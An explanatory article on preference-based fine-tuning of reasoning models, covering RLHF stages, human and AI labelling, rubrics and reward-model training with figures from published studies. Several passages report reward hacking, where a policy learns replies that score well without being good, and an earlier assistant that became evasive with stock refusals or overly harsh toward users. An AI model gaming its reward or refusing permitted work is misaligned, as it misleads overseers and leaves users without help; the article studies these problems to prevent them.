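# Preference-based fine-tuning of reasoning models

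## Preference-based fine-tuning and reasoning models: the basic ideas

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. It comes late in training, once the model can write fluently. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the judgements. OpenAI and other developers built these methods around models that answer immediately, in a few sentences or paragraphs. Reasoning models, which came into wide use from late 2024, write out their working before answering, sometimes in tens of thousands of words. Much of the older procedure may still suit them, but developers did not design it for outputs that long.

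A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, and OpenAI estimates in its help pages that 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. At each step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Pretraining, mostly on text from the web, sets these probabilities so that the model continues a document plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may not be an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

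Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn a language model into a usable assistant, and RLHF is one part of it. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the actions are tokens, so the policy is the language model being trained.

### The three stages of RLHF

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps: train the policy to imitate good answers, train a second model to score answers, then train the policy to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight changes to the data collection. To illustrate what each step does, we can use one of Lambert's example prompts, in which a user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking."

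The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person writes a good reply to the message, and training raises the probability of each token in that reply, given the tokens before it. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and label data, and used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT. After this stage, the model replies to the nervous speaker, whereas a pretrained model might have continued the message with more worries.

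Imitation has limits, though. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title) that good demonstrations are expensive and that there is rarely one correct reply when it comes to qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity. People often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write the ideal one.

The next stage collects comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same message. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests practising once and choosing one or two main points, and then recommends rest. A labeller marks the warmer reply as better. The two replies and the label make a preference pair. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 training prompts,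 which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

A preference label records which response a person chose but not why. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed since its last update. The person preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was correct, fuller or more careful, and the label doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

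Developers train the reward model on many such pairs. They usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model until the preferred reply in each pair tends to get the higher number. This lets the reward model score replies that no person has compared.

In the last stage, the policy writes new replies to the presentation message and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more probable and those in low-scoring replies less probable. PPO limits the size of each update, and over many rounds the replies move towards the warmer style. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the replies in place of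 the labellers. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for their judgement, so a policy can find replies that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Developers therefore normally add a penalty for moving too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced.

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF also differ in how detailed their training signal is. In supervised fine-tuning, the target for each token is the token the person wrote. RLHF gives one score to a whole reply, and the algorithm has to determine which tokens were responsible for it. Scoring replies lets RLHF use bad ones as well as good ones, because a low score makes the policy less likely to produce the same reply again.

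Two methods related to RLHF get the reward from a different source. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preference labels or scores that would otherwise come from people. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule or test checks whether the answer is correct, without using preferences. Lambert illustrates the difference with two prompts. One asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short program can extract the model's answer, compare it with 77 and award a 1 or a 0. The other asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which such a program can't score because clarity and completeness matter.

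### Reasoning traces and final answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or in many papers the chain of thought. The final answer comes after the trace and is the part meant for the user. The model generates both as ordinary tokens, and the output format marks where one ends and the other begins. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on one of the first reasoning models whose weights anyone could download, describes a template that tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. During training, the model earned a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the correct tags, and this reward had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer.

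Lambert shows the effect by asking two DeepSeek models for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, produces the poem immediately. DeepSeek-R1 first produces a trace longer than the poem. The trace lists images of bowls and sunlit water, contrasts the fish's small world with its sense of freedom, settles on a rhyme scheme and includes a reminder to avoid clichés. The example is useful because no rule can mark a poem correct. People give reasoning models many requests like this one, and preference judgements are the natural training signal for them.

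Users often never see the trace. According to OpenAI's developer guide, which covers its GPT-6.2 models, reasoning tokens are hidden but still take up space in the model's context and count towards the bill. The trace is also not always continuous, since some of the company's models can write visible text before their reasoning and between stretches of it.

The largest practical difference from the older setting is the length of the outputs. InstructGPT's developers capped each response at about 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words, and the demonstrations they trained it on averaged only 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts from customers. For DeepSeek-R1, the limit in training was 32,768 tokens per output, roughly 24,600 words. DeepSeek-AI also trained a sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand. After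 8,200 of its 10,400 training steps, the company doubled that model's limit to 65,536 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

These are upper limits, and easy questions take much less. OpenAI says a problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on its difficulty, and advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output combined.

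### Why reasoning training has mostly used checkable rewards

RLVR produced the first successful reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1. In training, the policy attempts a problem several times, a program checks only the final answers, and the update makes the successful attempts more probable, including their reasoning traces. A style of reasoning that tends to lead to correct answers therefore becomes more common, regardless of what a human reader would think of it.

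The main argument for a checker over a reward model is that under heavy training, the policy learns to game a reward model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in August 2024 that a reward model is "just a vibe check" that measures what looks good to human raters, which is a proxy for solving the problem. He argued that RLHF therefore cannot run for very long before the policy starts gaming the reward model. DeepSeek-AI gave the same reason for not using neural reward models in its reasoning tasks, and added that retraining such a model during the run would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process.

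Each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 outputs, so the full run scored more than five million outputs. In a run of that size, a scorer with a systematic error, such as favoring confident phrasing, would have millions of chances to reward outputs that benefit from the error. A scorer that compares the answer with a known number, such as 77, offers far less to exploit.

Relying on checkers limits training to a narrow range of tasks. In November 2024, the writer Aidan McLaughlin argued in *The Problem with Reasoners* that models like o1 would stay strong only where answers are easy to verify. He had once wondered how to train a system to write philosophy essays. He reasoned that a teacher's grades could serve as the reward, but that the system would then never surpass the teacher.

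Developers have known for years how to turn subjective preferences into a reward by training a reward model. They could let a reasoning model write its trace and its answer, score the answer with a reward model, and reinforce the traces that led to answers people prefer. The algorithms allow this because they need only a number for each output. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* of the course that goes with his book that RLHF and RLVR use the same algorithms.

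DeepSeek-R1, which came out two months after McLaughlin's essay, already had some of this in its training. Its second round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests, and a reward model scored the responses to the general requests. That reward model was trained on preference pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged, so this was RLAIF. DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps because it was concerned about reward hacking. Mixtures have since become normal. By 2026 Lambert was calling the clean line between RLHF and RLVR a teaching device that seldom matches practice.

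Researchers disagree about how much preference training a reasoning model can take. Pessimists argue that as training goes on, the responses that score higher are less reliably the better ones, and that a model with room for a long trace has more ways to exploit the difference. Optimists answer that judging is easier than producing: many people who could not write a good short story can recognise one. Developers could also keep retraining the reward model during the run, or let it reason before it gives a score. The pessimists are right that a reward model cannot support as much training as an answer key can, but experiments have to settle whether the safe amount is large enough to be useful.

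### Labels, reward model and optimiser

Whether RLHF suits reasoning models is three separate questions, about the labels, the reward model and the optimiser's settings, because any one of these could fail while the other two worked.

Preference labels are harder to collect when outputs include long reasoning traces. A labeller can read both replies to the nervous speaker in under a minute. A single output at DeepSeek-R1's length limit would take more than an hour and a half to read at an ordinary pace, and a preference pair contains two. If labellers read only the final answers, their labels would still record which answer people like. But the labels would carry no direct information about which trace was sounder, and a muddled trace can end in a good answer. An AI judge can process long texts quickly, but that doesn't establish whether its verdicts on them are reliable.

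A reward model trained on finished replies may not score reasoning traces well, because its training data contained little that resembles them. Traces include false starts and abandoned attempts. In one sample from the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model breaks off in the middle of an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait." and begins to re-examine its steps. That would be a fault in a reply to a customer, but in a trace it may be what leads to the right answer. Developers can include the trace in the reward model's input or leave it out, and either choice changes what the score measures.

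Optimiser settings chosen for short answers may not suit reasoning models. RLHF gives one score at the end of each output, and the algorithm must divide the credit among the output's tokens. The warm reply about the presentation has 48 words, or about 64 tokens. A DeepSeek-R1 output may have 32,768 tokens, and perhaps only a handful of them decided the result. PPO has settings for how far back along the output the final score reaches and how far the policy may move from its starting point, and their usual values date from when answers were short. GRPO and DPO, two later alternatives, each leave out one of the models that PPO-based training needs, so they have different settings to tune.

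## Getting preference labels from people and from AI models

### How people label

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI recruited contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To screen candidates, they asked them to flag sensitive text, rank several outputs for the same prompt and write replies to delicate requests. They compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies from 1 to 7. They loosely applied pass marks of 75% agreement and a grade of 6.

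The people OpenAI hired first rated each reply to a prompt for quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the replies to that prompt, with ties allowed. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because each ranking yields several preference pairs. The training set came to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI discarded the ties.

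The labels also depend on which criteria labellers are told to prioritize. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when it collected training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Pairs of these labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. In a second group, who had skipped the screening test and produced no training data, pairs agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so the labels contain real signal, but labellers still often disagree. Later work found similar levels of agreement. For the benchmark *HREF* (2024), researchers gave 50 people a qualification test, kept 16 of them, paid them $16 an hour and had four label each pair of replies. Agreement averaged 67% across 11 kinds of task and fell below 60% on one of them.

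Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the labels reflected only particular individuals' tastes. They split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with slightly lower accuracy, 69.6%. This test did not show whether the labellers resembled OpenAI's users. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

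### How an AI model labels

An AI labeller replaces the ranking session with a prompt. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how this was done at Google with PaLM 2 language models. One task was summarising Reddit posts. The labelling prompt opens with instructions, either a short request to pick the better of two summaries or a longer version that defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human labellers would. After the instructions, and sometimes worked examples, the prompt gives the post, the two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and an ending that makes "1" or "2" the natural next token. The researchers take the model's probabilities for those two tokens and rescale them to add up to 1.

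The order of the summaries affects the result. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries and asked again, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. They therefore run every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose summary A gets a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label is then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If a labeller always gave 0.9 to whichever summary came first, each summary would average 0.5, and the label would be a tie instead of a false preference.

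The labeller can also reason before choosing. In a first call, the model generates an explanation of which summary is better and why. The researchers then add the explanation to the prompt and measure the probabilities of "1" and "2". With the short instructions, reasoning first raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpful dialogue and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmless dialogue. With the long instructions, the gains were smaller, and there was no gain on harmless dialogue.

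The averaged probabilities are a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. A reward model trained on a soft label of 0.6 learns to score A a little above B, while a hard label pushes the two scores apart no matter how close the comparison was.

With the best prompt, the AI labeller agreed with human labels on summaries 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. The comparison favours the AI labeller because they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, which are presumably easier. Model size mattered more than prompt wording, since agreement fell to 73.8% with a smaller labeller and to 62.7% with the smallest.

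A fairer comparison has people and the model label the same pairs. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) does this with 200 pairs of texts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.17 with each other and 0.22 with OpenAI's GPT-4. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure was high on that task.

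### Constitutional AI

Anthropic was the first to train a model this way. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why. In place of human labels for harm, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

The first stage produced better examples for a model to imitate. A model trained only to be helpful was given requests such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and it complied. Anthropic then prompted the model to criticise its own reply against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the reply. After up to four rounds of this, Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies.

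Preference labels are collected in the second stage. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". As at Google, the label is the pair of probabilities for the two options. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. People supplied the 135,296 helpfulness labels. Anthropic trained one reward model on both sets, so about 42% of its labels came from people.

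Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, but they caused a problem when the labeller reasoned first. The model had usually chosen an option by the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were near 0 or 1 even when the two responses were almost equally good. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Anyone who uses a reasoning model as a labeller can expect the same problem, because these models normally settle on an answer during a long trace, before they give a verdict.

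Human evaluators judged Anthropic's new assistant, trained with AI harm labels, more harmless than models trained with human harm labels at a given level of helpfulness. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it appears, because the two kinds of training differed in their goals as well as in who did the labelling. Anthropic told the evaluators to prefer replies that explained themselves over evasive ones, but it had collected the older human labels under different instructions, and those labels favoured evasive replies.

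### Comparing human and AI labels directly

Lee and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They took existing datasets of human preferences for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They then trained a small PaLM 2 policy against each reward model using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to PPO. Three people independently judged each set of outputs.

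| Task | Measure | As judged | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue | Harmless replies: SFT | 64% | 64% |
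| Harmless dialogue | Harmless replies: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue | Harmless replies: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF on the first two tasks are not statistically significant. On harmlessness, the policy trained on AI labels did clearly better. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, so the last column shows estimates of what raters would have chosen if the outputs had been equally long. This adjustment removes more than half of the gain on summaries, but human and AI labels remain tied.

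Summaries in this experiment were limited to 128 tokens, and those from the trained policies averaged about 160 characters, which is very short for a reasoning model. The result is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for short answers, including the short final answer that may follow a long trace, but it is not evidence about labels on the traces themselves.

The main argument for using AI labels on longer outputs is that they cost less than human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, with the model labelling each pair in both orders. They estimated $0.67 for a human label, which involved reading 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. Neither figure includes the cost of training labellers or setting up the system. At the same rates, comparing two outputs at DeepSeek-R1's length limit would cost about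 $108 with a human labeller and about $4 with an AI labeller. The GPT-4 version sold at that price could not have read that much text at once, but current models can.

The team also tried direct scoring, which replaces the reward model with a language model that rates each output from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, so an even split between 7 and 8 counts as 7.5. This score, rescaled to between −1 and 1, is the reward. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the supervised baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. On summaries, they also preferred it 60% of the time to a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from the same small model. On helpful dialogue, the scorer was an exact copy of the policy before training.

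The advantage of direct scoring over a reward model should grow with longer training, because a reward model learns from the outputs of an early version of the policy and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. A general-purpose judge doesn't depend on those outputs. But the judge has to read every output of the run, which is expensive when traces are tens of thousands of tokens long. An AI labeller reads each pair only once, before training begins.

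Combining the two kinds of label did not help in one experiment. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both human and AI labels, and raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference was not significant. The experiment tested only one kind of mixture, and the researchers suggested others that might do better, such as using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then refining the policy with human labels.

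### Rubrics

Rubrics, a later form of AI feedback, spell out the reasons that a preference label leaves out. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a judge checks an answer against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The two essential items in its rubric are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three other items are important, including an explanation of why doctors correct the acidosis only partly at first. One item is optional, and one checks for a common pitfall.

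The score is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, so the weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. An answer that misses only the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, and one that misses only the optional remark scores 0.94. If the rubric has a single item, "the answer matches the known solution", the formula reduces to the reward used in RLVR. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall, but its scores are harder to explain.

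The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, used these scores to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% after training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings and 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer. Training with AI-written rubrics gave 32.0% when the AI wrote them without a reference answer and 35.9% when it had one. Training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8%.

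Gunjal and colleagues present this as a success for rubrics, but the reference answers also mattered. A rubric written without a reference answer scored 32.0%, about the same as the 31.7% for a plain rating made with one, and the best result used both. An AI model can evidently write a rubric about as well as a person can, provided it has a good answer to work from.

The experiment has several limitations. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. On a multiple-choice science exam, which avoids these problems, the best rubric method beat plain ratings by a smaller margin, 7% in relative terms. Training also allowed only 3,584 tokens of context, about a ninth of DeepSeek-R1's output limit.

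Rubrics suit reasoning models because they can be used alongside answer checking in the same training run. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which using a checker for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone. The survey also covers rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check on the final answer would miss.

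### Whether AI labels share one bias

Critics of AI labelling argue that agreement rates don't capture its main risk, which is systematic error. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out, but a single model repeats the same mistake across similar examples, and the reward model learns it as if it were a preference.

Taking the majority view of several people cancels some of their individual mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), individual labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority view of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the labellers' errors had been independent, the majority would have agreed with the researchers about 81% of the time. So people share some of their errors, perhaps because some pairs are hard for everyone.

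Instructions can also give all the labellers the same bias. Anthropic's earlier labellers rewarded evasive replies, and the assistant trained on their labels learned to answer sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that". Lambert lists preferences for long answers and certain formatting among the biases that enter human preference data unintentionally.

Asking one model repeatedly does not seem to have the same effect as asking more people. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement with human labels fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, though random sampling may have contributed by making each explanation worse. Varying the question looks more promising. Bai and colleagues got a noticeably more robust reward model by drawing on 16 principles instead of using one for every label.

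A bias did get through in the same project. With too much training, Anthropic's model became overly harsh with users who made harmful requests, or padded its replies with lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Once the researchers noticed the harshness, they reduced it by rewriting principles to discourage overreaction.

Both human and AI labels can carry a shared bias, so the critics are right about AI labels but give human labels too much credit. The bias is more worrying in AI labels because one model may label an entire dataset, with no other labeller to reveal it, and because the policy has time to exploit it during a long training run. Developers can cancel a bias they know about, as Lee and colleagues did with position bias, but they need judgements from outside the model to find others.

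### The work that remains for people

People still decide what the labeller should look for. Anthropic's 16 principles determined more than half of its labels, yet Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should redevelop them. People also supply many of the prompts. They wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests in Anthropic's set, and a model used these as a starting point to write another 140,335. For rubrics, people contribute reference answers, and good ones are scarce.

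Large developers still use human preference labels. Lambert writes that academic studies find AI labels about as effective as human ones, but that the leading labs still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lee and colleagues, whose results are among the most favourable to AI labels, say that trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

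People are also still needed to audit AI labels. One way to save money is to use AI labels for training and human labels for testing. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), a study of whether a model's internal state predicts if its reasoning will succeed, did this with correctness labels. GPT-4o mini marked the training answers, and graduate students, paid €16 an hour, marked a test set of 1,000. The students and GPT-4o mini agreed on 91% to 95% of answers, depending on the dataset.

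Preference labels are hard to audit because there is no reference answer and people agree with each other only about three quarters of the time. An AI labeller that matches people 75% of the time could be as good as another person, or it could have a consistent bias. To find out which, an auditor has to look at the cases where the AI labeller and people disagree. If the AI labeller chose the longer answer in most of them, it has a bias toward length that training will amplify.

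The auditors also need to be different from the labellers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that testing a model with the people who labelled its training data shows only that it has learned to please them. The same applies when one model judges in both training and testing. For reasoning models, a small human audit of final answers is affordable, but including the traces would be too expensive, at least at Google's 2023 rate, which would put 1,000 full-length pairs at about $108,000.

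## Training the reward model

Developers usually use the labels, whether from people or an AI model, to train a scalar reward model, which is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score. The model computes a long list of numbers at each token. The new layer computes the score from the list at the final token of the reply, when the model has processed the whole text.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

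A preference label doesn't include a target score. It records only which of two replies won, so training needs a formula that connects two scores to a choice. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking from paired comparisons. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, give it in this form, where r is the score:

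P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices probable, by minimising

loss = −ln P(preferred reply beats the other)

Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply to the nervous speaker at 1.2 and the brisk one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives the warm reply a 69% chance of being preferred. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller preferred the warm reply, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller preferred the brisk one.

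The size of the gradient on each of the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the outcome that contradicts the label, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly affect it, while confident mistakes affect it most. This makes training efficient when the labels are right, but it also means that a wrong label affects the model most when the model was confident in the correct ranking.

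The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so training doesn't prevent the model from scoring every reply to one prompt above every reply to another. A score of 1.2 is therefore high or low only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

The same loss works with soft labels. With a label of 0.6 for A, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, whereas with a hard label for A, the loss keeps falling as that difference grows.

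The loss depends only on the score at the last token. The new layer can also produce a score at any earlier token, but training does not give those scores a meaning. This hardly matters for a 64-token reply, but it matters for a 30,000-token trace, where a plot of a standard reward model's scores may not show where the reasoning went wrong. PPO's value model predicts the outcome at every token, but it has to learn this separately, even when developers start it from a copy of the reward model.

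### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek-AI trained a reasoning model from start to finish. DeepSeek-AI took non-reasoning prompts from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data, and paired each prompt with two candidate replies. DeepSeek-V3 judged the replies. It was told to write its own answer first, then compare both replies with it, looking for mistakes and missing information and considering whether each reply was helpful, relevant and concise. It then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first reply being "significantly better", through a tie, to the second being "significantly better".

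DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the replies chosen at random. DeepSeek-AI averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. The company doesn't say what number it assigned to each verdict. If a slight win counted as 1 and a significant win as 2, a pair could be kept only if at least one verdict was "significantly better", because four slight wins for the same reply would average exactly 1.

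In Google's experiments, Lee and colleagues instead kept close pairs and gave them soft labels. Dropping these pairs removes many doubtful labels, but it also leaves the reward model untrained on close comparisons. The model will have to make such comparisons during reinforcement learning, because the outputs it ranks all come from the same policy and are often about equally good.

DeepSeek-AI also made sure that preferred and rejected replies had similar lengths across the dataset. Without this step, a reward model could reduce its loss just by scoring longer replies higher. The resulting dataset had 66,000 pairs. The reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1 plus a scoring layer. DeepSeek-AI trained it for one pass through the data, with 256 pairs per update, or about 258 updates.

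DeepSeek-AI limited training texts to 8,192 tokens but set no limit when the model scored new outputs, which could be four times as long. The mismatch is smaller for the helpfulness model because it reads only the final answer. A second model, for safety, also reads the trace, and DeepSeek-AI trained it with the same settings. Most outputs probably still fitted within 8,192 tokens. Among the examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, those for general requests averaged about 1,420 tokens, and those for mathematics about 6,090. But an unusually long trace would far exceed the length of any text the safety model had trained on.

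The safety model's training data consisted of 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. This is pointwise training, in which the model learns from one response at a time rather than from pairs. The usual loss treats 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) as the probability that the response is safe, so a score of 1.2 would mean 77%. Here adding 10 to every score would change the loss a great deal, and a score of zero means that safe and unsafe are equally likely. Pointwise labels suit safety better than pairs do, since two responses can both be unacceptable and a preference label would still mark one of them as better.

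Each general prompt used in reinforcement learning belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the score from that set's reward model counted. Anthropic had instead trained a single reward model on both kinds of label. With separate reward models, developers don't have to decide how much helpfulness justifies a given amount of risk. But on a safety prompt, a refusal without an explanation can score as high as one with an explanation, which is how Anthropic's earlier assistant became evasive.

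### Reward models that reason before they score

A scalar reward model scores a reply in one pass through the text, so it has to detect any error in a long calculation without writing out intermediate steps. A reasoning reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. DeepSeek-V3 did something similar when it labelled pairs, but a reasoning reward model is also trained on preference pairs.

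In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built such models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from the open Qwen2.5 models. They prompt the model to decide first whether the request is a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, the model solves the problem itself and checks both replies against its solution. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights and applies them. In both cases, it ends by naming the better reply, A or B.

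Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates about 8,700 worked judgements by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of its verdicts contradicted the label. For those, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 Claude's draft and the labelled verdict, and had it write a corrected judgement. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another roughly as often, so some of Claude's "errors" may have been reasonable opinions that o3 was then made to argue against.

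The second stage is reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs, using GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. This is RLVR with the preference label as the correct answer, although preference labels are much less reliable than answers to arithmetic problems. The reward also depends only on the verdict, so it does little to correct mistakes in the model's argument for it. In one of the paper's examples, two replies list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The finished model gives accuracy 40% of the weight and picks the more accurate list, whereas a version without the first stage picks the other for being comprehensive and tidy. But the finished model also argues that vision loss is not typical of the disease, when eye damage is one of its well-known complications.

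Researchers compare reward models on collections of labelled pairs, and the result is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the preferred reply. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench concentrates on subtle errors and misleading differences in style, and RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios. Here is the best version of RM-R1 beside the best scalar model in the comparison, which has more than twice as many parameters:

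| Benchmark | INF-ORM (scalar, 70 billion) | RM-R1 (reasoning, 32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench | 70.9 | 83.9 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 69.8 |
| Average | 78.8 | 81.5 |

The reasoning model's lead over the scalar model comes entirely from RM-Bench, mostly from mathematics (91.8 against 65.6) and code (74.1 against 56.8). The scalar model scores higher on the other two benchmarks. Reasoning helps most when someone could find the errors in a reply by working through it, but in those cases developers can often use a checker instead of a reward model.

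These two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so a second comparison is more informative. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same pairs to name the winner without reasoning first. It averaged 77.4, compared with 81.2 for the version that reasoned. On RMB, where mathematics matters less, the gap was 7 points.

The researchers also had to clean the data. In about 30% of a popular preference dataset, a certain formatting marker appeared in every rejected reply and none of the preferred ones. A reward model could have learned to rely on the marker and ignore everything else, the same kind of shortcut that DeepSeek-AI blocked by matching lengths.

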